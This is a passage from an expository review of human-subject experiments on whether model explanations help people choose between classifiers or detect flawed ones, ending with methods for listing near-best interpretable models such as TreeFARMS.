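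*Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) repeated this test with the same kinds of reviews and planted features. Its method, CLE, extends LIME by also giving weights to pairs of words, so that "not" and "bad" can each count against a film while "not bad" counts in its favour. Explanations from CLE and LIME led to the choice of the better forest about equally often, those from the greedy method did so less often, and random explanations did so about 50% of the time.

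The agreement between the two papers is good evidence that the explanations contain the information needed to choose. But the program had perfect prior knowledge, which people don't have, so it identified every planted feature and never mistook a real one for a planted one.

### The newsgroup experiment

For the test with people, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. They trained another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of the features that would not generalize. To measure performance outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about each subject.

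| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on the web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A team that chose by held-out score would have picked the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages.

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each judge saw six messages, with the six most important words for each classifier side by side, and then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 judges each, combining explanations from either LIME or the greedy method with messages that were either random or chosen by the submodular pick.

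In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, judges chose the better classifier 89% of the time with LIME and the submodular pick. They also did well in the other three versions, but the submodular pick greatly improved their choices, and they chose better with LIME than with the greedy method under either way of selecting messages.

Under the override rule from earlier, a judge should switch models when the chance of failure is greater than g / (g + L). If the headers remained useful in deployment, the original classifier would be better by g = 94.0 − 88.6 = 5.4 points. On the web pages, it was worse by L = 69.0 − 57.3 = 11.7 points. The threshold is therefore 5.4 / 17.1, or about 32%. Anyone who put the chance of having to work without the newsgroup clues above 32% should have switched to the cleaned classifier. For a team planning to classify web pages, that chance was close to 100%, because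 web pages don't have newsgroup headers. A team sorting more messages from the same newsgroups should have kept the original.

### Deleting the suspicious words

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten messages, with ten important words for each, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. For each person, the researchers removed the marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier. They showed each of these ten classifiers to five more people, which led to 50 new classifiers, and then repeated the step to get 250. None of the workers saw or knew about the web pages.

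The classifiers improved on the web pages by an average of about 20 percentage points after three rounds, according to *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, a student's seminar report (Grassal, 2018). That would bring the original 57.3% to about 77%, above the 69.0% of the classifier that the researchers had cleaned themselves. Each person spent an average of 3.6 minutes on a round, so the three rounds that produced each final classifier took just under 11 minutes.

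With the submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words, 174 of which were each chosen by at least half of the workers. This high agreement suggests that ordinary knowledge was enough to recognise the irrelevant words in this dataset. With random messages, the workers removed 157 words and their classifiers improved less.

In some ways this is stronger evidence than the choice experiment. The workers could have made the classifier worse by deleting useful words, and they had to judge many words separately instead of choosing once between two options. But they knew their job was to find words to delete, and the classifier had plenty of bad ones.

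### What the newsgroup experiment could not show

All 400 judges in the choice experiment looked at the same two classifiers. A result of 89% from 100 judges has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 94%, but that interval applies only to how often similar people would choose correctly between these two classifiers, not between another pair. The flaw was also unusually easy to recognise, since people need little knowledge of religion to see that the word "Host" has nothing to do with atheism.

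The experiment also had no group that chose without explanations. Comparing its four versions therefore shows that some explanations and some messages helped more than others, but not how well people would have done with only the messages and predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems. This suggests that people without explanations would have done much worse, although that study used a different task.

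*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) proposes the missing comparison, between people who see only two models' decisions and people who also see explanations. Both groups predict which model will do better on an unseen test set, and the difference in their accuracy measures what the explanations contribute. In a harder version, people predict which model will transfer better to a new kind of data, such as Twitter posts when the examples came from Reddit.

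Ribeiro and colleagues also don't mention telling the judges how accurate the classifiers were. A developer would normally know that the original classifier scored 5.4 points higher and would have to decide whether the suspicious words outweighed that difference. The experiment also couldn't show whether people would wrongly reject a higher-scoring classifier that was actually better, because the higher-scoring classifier was the worse one.

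### Pairs without an absurd feature

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, set up a similar choice with two pairs of neural networks. One pair classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The worse network had trained for one pass through the data and the better one for eight. The other pair sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. The worse network in this pair had learned each subject from a single branch, such as quantum physics for physics. The better networks had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90 and 0.94, and the worse ones 0.81 and 0.85.

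Judges saw one text at a time, with up to three highlighted words or phrases from each network, and chose the network they found more reasonable. Both networks had put the text in the same class, so only the highlights could guide the choice. A correct choice earned the explanation method 1 point if the judge was confident and 0.5 if unsure. A wrong choice lost it the same amount, and "no preference" scored zero. The researchers compared seven explanation methods with two controls that highlighted text at random.

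On the Amazon reviews, the best method averaged 0.07, which was not significantly better than the 0.02 for the random highlights. LIME averaged −0.02. Three people answered each question, and their agreement was barely above chance.

On the abstracts, where the judges were graduates and students in technical subjects, the best method averaged 0.12, LIME averaged 0.03, and the random highlights averaged about −0.11. The best method reached 0.24 on texts that both networks had classified correctly, which would correspond to 62% correct choices if every judge had confidently preferred one network. No method clearly helped on texts that both networks had misclassified, perhaps because the evidence for a wrong answer looks unconvincing even when it comes from a good network.

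The Amazon result is not very surprising. A network that stopped training early makes more mistakes, but it may not rely on anything a reader would recognise as silly. The judges also had less information than those in the newsgroup experiment, who saw six messages before they chose.

Some of the judges' reasons had little to do with the networks. When two explanations were similar in meaning, judges tended to prefer the one with more highlighted phrases. This counted against a method that often showed fewer phrases for the better network. Judges also marked down highlights that started or ended in odd places, such as one that ran from one sentence into the next.

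In another part of the study, people saw only the words LIME had highlighted and guessed which class the network had chosen. LIME did very well, averaging about 0.7 on both datasets, and 0.64 even when the network's prediction was wrong. Words that make a prediction look well supported can therefore be almost useless for telling a good network from a worse one.

### Belief bias

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) offers a psychological account of when people choose well. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits one's prior beliefs instead of by its logic. For example, the argument "all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is logically valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly. Time pressure makes the bias stronger,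 which matters for experiments with online workers who earn more by working quickly.

In the newsgroup experiment, the better classifier also looked more sensible. People could pick it by choosing the list of words that seemed more relevant to religion, without thinking about how either classifier worked. González and colleagues wanted to know what would happen when that strategy was less useful.

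One experiment used three models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a passage of text. The good one was BERT, trained on a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The medium one was a smaller version of BERT with an F1 score about 20 points lower. The bad one was trained to find the last word of the question and select its first appearance in the passage, whatever the question meant.

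The judges saw the ten words that most influenced each of two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. Half of the word lists were based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word. The other half were based on integrated gradients, which add up that response along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Pair of models | Correct choices, plain gradients | Correct choices, integrated gradients |
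|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | 89% | 95% |
| Good and medium | 85% | 52% |

When the pair included the bad model, the judges did well with either method (89% and 95%, not a statistically significant difference). When it included the medium model, they still did well with plain gradients but were close to guessing with integrated gradients. A 20-point gap is large, and a held-out score would have shown it immediately.

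Judges who saw integrated gradients for the good and medium models complained about irrelevant highlighted words in half of their answers about how the worse model would fail, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues leave open the possibility that integrated gradients was still the more faithful method. If so, the words that looked irrelevant did influence the models, and an engineer might have made better use of them than a lay judge could.

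In the experiment, 48 judges made 30 choices each. Every figure in the table is based on 360 choices, but these came from only about 12 people if the groups were equal. The drop to 52% is too big to dismiss as noise in the individual choices, though a few careless or confused judges could have exaggerated it.

A second experiment by González and colleagues included a group without explanations. The 123 participants tried to predict the phrase a model would select, and saw the model's real answer after each attempt. Without explanations, participants predicted the bad model's answer only 16% of the time and instead gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time. They kept expecting the model to behave sensibly, even after repeatedly seeing that it did not. Participants predicted the bad model's answer 69% of the time with plain gradients and 58% with integrated gradients. For the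 good model, they did better with integrated gradients (84%) than with plain gradients (79%), so an experiment with only that model would have favoured integrated gradients, even though they were less helpful for understanding the bad model.

The newsgroup judges may still have been right to rely on their beliefs. Although prior belief is a distraction in a logic test, it is what a person can contribute when choosing a model, and Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed using it in this way. But it helps only when the worse model does something that conflicts with what the judge knows. If both models look sensible, or if the explanation makes both look odd, the judge has little basis for choosing and may fall back on cues such as the number of highlighted words.

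### Three image classifiers and a chatbot

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested whether people choose better between models after a chance to ask questions about explanations of the models' decisions. They recruited 60 people from a range of academic subjects, none of whom had worked on explaining AI. Participants had to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers, whose accuracies on the ImageNet photographs were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. The classifiers made identical decisions on the images shown, so only their explanations differed.

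People made their choices, spent time on the explanations, and then chose again. One group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had trained to answer questions about explanations. Another talked to the general model it was based on, and a third studied the explanations alone for 15 minutes. Within each group, each person saw explanations from either LIME or one of three other methods.

Before this session, the people in the last two groups who saw LIME explanations chose the best classifier 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Afterwards, accuracy fell to 32% for those who studied alone and rose to 44% for those who talked to the general model. These changes could easily be chance, because each combination of group and explanation method had only about five people. Across all the methods, however, the groups differed significantly in how much they improved, and the people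 who used the specially trained chatbot did best. The explanation method made an even bigger difference, and people chose most accurately with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that count towards the prediction.

The researchers wanted to test whether people understood the explanations, so they selected images on which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable ones. Someone who understood the explanations would therefore choose correctly. Because of this selection, the experiment can't show how often explanations identify the better classifier on ordinary images. But even on the selected images, people who saw LIME explanations started close to chance, so a team shouldn't assume that an untrained person will know what to look for.

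### Combining the two kinds of mistake

In the later experiments with people, unlike the newsgroup one, the model with the higher test score was also the better model. A judge who picked the other model was in effect wrongly rejecting the higher-scoring one, so the results give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, which the newsgroup experiment could not measure. For the good and medium models of González and colleagues, this rate was 15% with plain gradients and 48% with integrated gradients.

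Suppose that, as in the newsgroup experiment, a judge rejects 89% of bad leaders and the stakes are g = 5.4 and L = 11.7. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 15%, following the judge's objections beats following the score when the leader's suspect feature fails in more than about 7% of such choices. If the false-alarm rate is 48%, the feature has to fail in more than about 20% of them.

These figures combine different people, tasks and explanation methods, so they are only an illustration. The real false-alarm rate could be lower, because a judge who knew that one model led by 20 points would be more reluctant to reject it. It could also be higher, because two models with nearly equal scores may be harder to tell apart. To measure both rates properly, an experiment would need many pairs of models, some with misleading scores and some with sound ones. Every judge would see the scores, but only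 half would see the explanations.

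## Experiments on whether people notice a flawed model

People shown a single model have to decide whether it is good enough to use, rather than which of two models looks more sensible. In experiments on this judgement, people caught a flaw most often when the explanation could show it, when they already suspected it, when the explanation was faithful to the model, and when they had little else to look at.

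### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

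| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Because the same students answered twice, some of the change may have come from seeing the photographs again or from suspecting a trick in the repeated questions. A group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much. The experiment also had no unflawed classifier, so, like the newsgroup experiment, it can't show how often people would mistake a good classifier for a flawed one.

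Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the test with separate groups of online workers. Some groups saw heat maps from one of six explanation methods, and another saw no explanation. A control group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without the classifier. The researchers asked people to predict the classifier's answers rather than say whether they trusted it. In each of three rounds, people studied five examples and then predicted the answers for seven new photographs without heat maps. The classifier misclassified half of the photographs, so recognising the animal did not help people predict its answers.

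In the last round, people who had seen no explanations predicted the answer correctly 62.9% of the time, and the control group did so 61.4% of the time. Those who had seen heat maps from the best method, Grad-CAM, were right 84.1% of the time. This is better evidence that explanations can reveal the snow shortcut than the original test provided, although participants didn't have to decide whether to use the classifier.

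### What a heat map can show

Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment on two other tasks. One used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The other used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. The table shows how accurately people predicted the model's output, averaged over the three rounds.

| Task | No explanation | Best of the six methods |
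|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% |

Picking the best of six methods slightly overstates how much the explanations help, but even the best did not help people on the fox task. The researchers' main hypothesis is that a heat map shows which parts of an image a model uses, but not which features of those parts it responds to. That is enough to expose a classifier that relies on snow instead of the animal. If a classifier relies on the ears of both kinds of fox, however, the heat map doesn't show whether it is responding to their length, shape or colour. In support of this hypothesis, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. There were only three tasks, though, so some other difference between them could also explain the pattern. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel,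 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, concludes that heat maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

Heat maps have particular trouble distinguishing colour from shape because both occupy the same pixels. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) designed a test around this problem, using generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, the "Peeky", whose legs point inwards, and the "Stretchy", whose legs point outwards. In pictures where the legs pointed too little either way to identify the animal, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so a network could gain accuracy by using colour. The trained network was right 96.7% of the time. Changing an animal's legs changed 41.7% of the network's answers and changing the colour changed 7.1%. Changing the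 background changed 2.6%, in no consistent direction.

The researchers recruited 240 people, showed each person one of three displays, and kept the answers of the 192 who had understood the instructions. The simplest display was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's answer and confidence, with no information about how the network worked. Another highlighted regions of pictures that matched "concepts" found automatically inside the network.

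The remaining display used counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a picture that receive a different score. The network turned each picture x into a list of features φ(x) and then scored those features with a list of weights w. Because the researchers had built φ so that it could also run backwards, they could shift the features and turn the result into a new picture:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw)

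The shift changes the score by α times the sum of the squared weights. In a row of such pictures with increasing α, the animal gradually changes from one the network clearly classifies as a Peeky to one it clearly classifies as a Stretchy.

People then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which would be 50% from guessing. The correct answer was "relevant" for legs and colour and "irrelevant" for background and posture.

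| Display | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

The counterfactuals, a fairly sophisticated form of explanation, did little better overall than a well-organised grid of examples, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants shown concepts did worse than guessing. The concept highlights usually covered the whole animal, and people couldn't tell whether that meant colour, shape or something else. In an earlier study with a simple display of examples, *Two4Two* (2021), 43% of 30 participants found one planted bias and 47% found the other.

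Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, but they also produced more false alarms about the background. The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, and some people took this as a sign that it mattered. Averaged over background and posture, people wrongly called an irrelevant attribute relevant 25% of the time with counterfactuals and 17% with the grid. The ratio of hits on colour to false alarms is about 3.3 for counterfactuals and 3.5 for the grid. Both are close to the careful judge's ratio of 4 in the earlier example, but that judge gave one verdict on a whole model. Someone who objects to a model if any attribute looks wrong can make a mistake on each attribute. With two irrelevant attributes and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 44% with counterfactuals and 33% with the grid.

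### Noticing a flaw without rejecting the model

Sixt and colleagues asked about attributes because people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. That may be reasonable if the bias seems small or the alternative is no model. But it means an explanation can reveal a flaw without changing the decision.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and heat maps from one of three methods. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models were sound. Others relied on the background, had been trained on wrongly labelled examples, or had lost part of what they had learned because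 the researchers reset some of their weights. In another condition, a sound model classified breeds it had never seen.

The median rating for the sound model was 4 with two of the heat map methods and 3 with the third. For the model trained on wrong labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1. Testers also rejected the model with reset weights and the one given unfamiliar breeds. But in all three cases, they relied mainly on the model's wrong answers and seldom on the heat maps. For the model that used the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, and the ratings were more spread out. Most testers said the heat maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

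The testers were therefore most decisive about faults that an accuracy score would also have caught, and least decisive about the shortcut, where a team would need their help. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the testers may have relied on the model's answers because of the task, since people can often see for themselves that a model has named the wrong breed. They might pay more attention to the explanations if they couldn't check the answers.

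### A suspicion held beforehand

In the successful cases so far, people had some idea of what to look for. The students in the husky test had studied machine learning and saw two mistakes that pointed to the snow. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether people notice a flawed model without such a hint.

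The researchers created shortcuts by altering the training pictures of a single class. In a set of children's hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on a shortcut, they added it to pictures the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the model's answer changed to the class altered in training. They called a model flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

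Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. One group saw heat maps, one saw the training pictures that had most influenced each answer, and one saw no explanation. A fourth group saw results from TCAV, a method that tests a model for a concept the user chooses, such as a tag. The user supplies pictures that contain the concept, and TCAV finds the direction inside the network that separates them from other pictures. It then measures how strongly a class's score responds to movement in that direction. The table gives the median ratings.

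| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when warned. People who were warned but saw no explanation did not clearly reject it, giving it a 4.

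The success of TCAV may be partly due to general suspicion, because the warning lowered that group's median rating by one point for both the sound and the flawed model. The gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning, and the same was true for heat maps. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm this explanation or rule it out.

The researchers also measured the explanations without human judges. They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the shortcut, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For the hand X-rays, heat maps of models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81. Heat maps of sound models given the same tagged X-rays scored 0.46 to 0.61. The heat maps highlighted the tag somewhat even when the model ignored it, so someone who read them correctly could still reject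 a good model. For the blurred background, heat maps of the flawed models scored only 0.13 to 0.35 across all the tasks, so people had little chance of seeing that shortcut even if they suspected it.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible shortcut to use pictures that contain it and explain the model's output for the class it favours. For example, a tag that appears only on young children's X-rays won't show up in the heat map of an untagged X-ray. A team therefore has to suspect the shortcut before it can choose the right pictures.

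### Explanations that highlight the wrong place

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied the accuracy of an explanation while keeping its appearance the same. They showed 200 people jagged lines, each made of 200 points. Each line had a peak or valley 30 points wide added somewhere along it, and a simulated AI classified the line by which of the two it was. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made the added one hard to pick out. The explanation was a coloured band meant to mark its location. Some people saw the band in exactly the right place, while others saw it shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place.

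After 20 practice lines with feedback, people predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and people who saw 70% or 55% overlap did little better than chance. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even a perfectly placed band did not guarantee understanding, since only 23 of the 51 people who saw one predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly.

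People's confidence fell much less than their accuracy. At 100% overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, when their predictions were almost random, 37% still agreed. A team therefore can't rely on its judges to say when an explanation has misled them.

The simulated AI always gave the right answer, so the experiment tested understanding rather than whether people catch flaws. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a badly placed band is worse than no band.

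These results seem to conflict with those of Colin and colleagues, who found that a standard test of faithfulness, which deletes the most highlighted pixels, did not predict which heat maps helped people. But the six methods they tested also produced heat maps that looked different, and the differences in faithfulness may have been too small to matter. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the band, by a large amount.

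People can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. Many of the altered inputs that LIME uses look unlike any real case. A lender whose model rejects applicants because of their race could add a component that recognises altered inputs and judges them by income. LIME would then attribute the model's decisions to income, even though the model would still reject real applicants because of their race. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies of such manipulation. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that people could build models that fool LIME and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that misleading explanations could raise experts' trust in an untrustworthy model.

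A team comparing its own models has little reason to mislead itself this way, but a hospital buying a model from a company that also supplies the explanations should run its own tests on real cases.

### Detail that raises trust

Even accurate information can make people less critical. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when the model is simple and they can see how it works. The study used models that predict house prices, varying how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings. It measured how well people could predict the model's answers, how closely they followed them, and whether they noticed its errors. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of the results, people struggled to find faults in these models even when they could see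 the weight on every feature.

Professional data scientists have this problem too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 use explanation tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197 more. The tools were SHAP and one that fits generalized additive models, the type of model in which Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern. According to a class summary of the paper by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

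The clearest demonstration is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026), which used a model that predicted whether American law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass, using no other information. Its accuracy was still 93.7% because most people in the data had passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

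The researchers showed each of 83 people eight exam candidates and the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the model's origin. Another also saw accuracy statistics. The last group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but none of it revealed which features the model used. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

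People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with an average of 69.5% for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the other two groups. They also reported more trust in the model than people who saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more. Nobody worked out the model's full rule.

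Most of these displays were not explanations by the definition used here, because they didn't show what the predictions depended on. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the measures that would have revealed the model's flaw, such as how much each feature mattered. Telling people in one line that the model used only race and gender would probably have alerted most of them, though the experiment didn't test this. It did show that people can mistake a large amount of information for evidence that a model is sound. A team preparing material for expert reviewers should therefore leave out anything that doesn't help reviewers judge what the model depends on, and should report the model's accuracy next to that of a trivial rule.

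### Lay judges and weak explanations

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments gave poor tools to people not equipped to use them. Both Colin et al. and Sixt et al. recruited ordinary online workers. Colin et al. acknowledge that their measure ignores expertise, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

The objection is strengthened by the fact that several of the tasks deliberately excluded prior knowledge, so that people could succeed only by reading the explanations. Participants knew nothing about Peekies and Stretchies beforehand, and the jagged lines had no meaning. But someone choosing between real models is supposed to contribute knowledge of the subject. A radiologist doesn't need 50 pictures to work out whether a metal marker is relevant to pneumonia. These experiments measure how well people can tell what a model is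 using, which is the first step in recognising that it is using the wrong thing.

Technical expertise seems to help less than defenders of human judgment might hope. About half of the 200 people in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues were machine learning researchers, practitioners or others very familiar with the field, and the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues used such tools professionally. Subject knowledge may matter more, but the experiments with planted image flaws did not recruit specialists, such as radiologists to judge X-ray models.

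Some evidence also supports the complaint about weak explanations. In the tests with human judges, counterfactuals revealed a colour bias that many people missed in a grid of examples, and TCAV did better than heat maps when people had been warned. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to the finding on unknown shortcuts, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect them after all, and proposes a way to score how well different methods do this. Such a score can show that an explanation contains signs of a flaw, but a person still has to notice them, and people in the experiments often missed clearly visible signs.

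## Listing all the near-best models and letting experts choose or edit

In most experiments so far, people judged whatever models the researchers' training happened to return. If those models all share a flaw, recognising the flaw doesn't provide a better model. An alternative is to compute the whole Rashomon set of readable models, which contains all those that perform almost as well as the best, and let someone who knows the subject choose. Since 2022, researchers have published algorithms that compute such sets, exactly or approximately, for several kinds of simple model.

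### Equal scores from different features

Rudin and colleagues tried seven types of model for predicting loan defaults from credit data with 23 features. Test accuracies ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for the additive risk model. Each figure varied by about two points between test samples, so most of the models were effectively tied, which left many to choose from.

The table shows how much the loss rose for four of these models when the researchers scrambled one of three features. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, and a support vector machine here classifies people by their similarity to training examples.

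| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Share of revolving credit in use scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

Suppose a lender knows that the supplier of the external risk estimate is about to change its formula. The lender has good reason to avoid the boosted trees, and loses no accuracy by using logistic regression instead. But if scrambling a feature changes little, that doesn't prove the model ignores the information, because the model may spread its weight over several correlated features.

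Much simpler models did about as well on the same data. A decision tree with seven leaves (end points, each with one prediction) was about 72% accurate, and a GAM with 11 features was 72.3% accurate. Each took a few seconds to compute.

### How to list every good tree

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list every near-best tree. Even with only ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one.

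TreeFARMS scores each tree by an objective to be kept low:

objective = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is a penalty that favours small trees. An existing algorithm finds the lowest possible objective. TreeFARMS then sets a threshold at (1 + ε) times that value and looks for every tree at or below it.

TreeFARMS does this by branch and bound. It builds trees one question at a time and discards any that cannot finish under the threshold. For example, if λ is 0.01, the lowest objective is 0.25 and ε is 10%, the threshold is 0.275. Suppose a half-built tree has four leaves, and the leaves that are already final misclassify 24% of the training examples. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, its objective would be 0.24 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.28, so TreeFARMS can discard it and every tree that would grow from it. TreeFARMS tightens the bound by also counting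 mistakes that no tree can avoid, such as misclassifying one of two people who have identical features but different outcomes. A search for the single best tree would also discard trees that can't beat the best one found so far, but TreeFARMS has to keep them if they might finish under the threshold.

On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-best trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random in proportion to their plausibility found 488 distinct trees, and methods that retrain on random parts of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not near-best. A team that retrains a model a few dozen times therefore shows an expert very few of the near-best models available.

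The list is also useful if someone later objects to the metric or the data. In one example from Xin and colleagues, the tree with the best accuracy objective gave everyone the same prediction, but the list also contained a six-leaf tree that was best when both classes counted equally. They also proved that the list contains the tree that would be best after deleting any K of the n training examples, provided that

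ε ≥ 2K / (n × lowest objective).

When the lowest objective is 0.25, deleting 1% of the examples requires an ε of at least 8%. So if an expert finds that 1% of the records are faulty, the best tree for the remaining data is already on the 10% list.

### A rule that cuts the list

Suppose six models predict whether patients will need hospital admission, and a team treats models as tied if their error is within one percentage point of the best. The table shows each model's predicted risk for an otherwise average patient in three age groups.

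| Model | Error | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 20% | 52% | 45% |
| B | 20.2% | 22% | 41% | 58% |
| C | 20.3% | 38% | 31% | 60% |
| D | 20.5% | 25% | 47% | 47% |
| E | 20.6% | 18% | 55% | 49% |
| F | 20.8% | 28% | 36% | 57% |

A doctor says the risk should never fall as patients get older. This monotonicity rule removes A, C and E. If the doctor insists that the risk rise from each group to the next, that removes D too. The team would then choose B, which has the lower error of the remaining two.

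Choosing B over A loses 0.2 points of accuracy if the doctor is wrong. If A would do five points worse than B in deployment when the doctor is right, the override rule from earlier justifies the switch once the doctor's confidence exceeds 0.2 / 5.2, or about 4%. But the rule about age checks only age, so B may have some other flaw that nobody thought to rule out.

### Curves, points and larger searches

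A GAM has infinitely many near-best versions, because anyone can move its curves by tiny amounts. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, therefore describe the set by its shape instead of listing its members. They divide each feature into ranges and give each range a weight. For fixed ranges, the near-best weights form a rounded region, which they approximate with an ellipsoid:

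(ω − ω꜀)ᵀ Q (ω − ω꜀) ≤ 1

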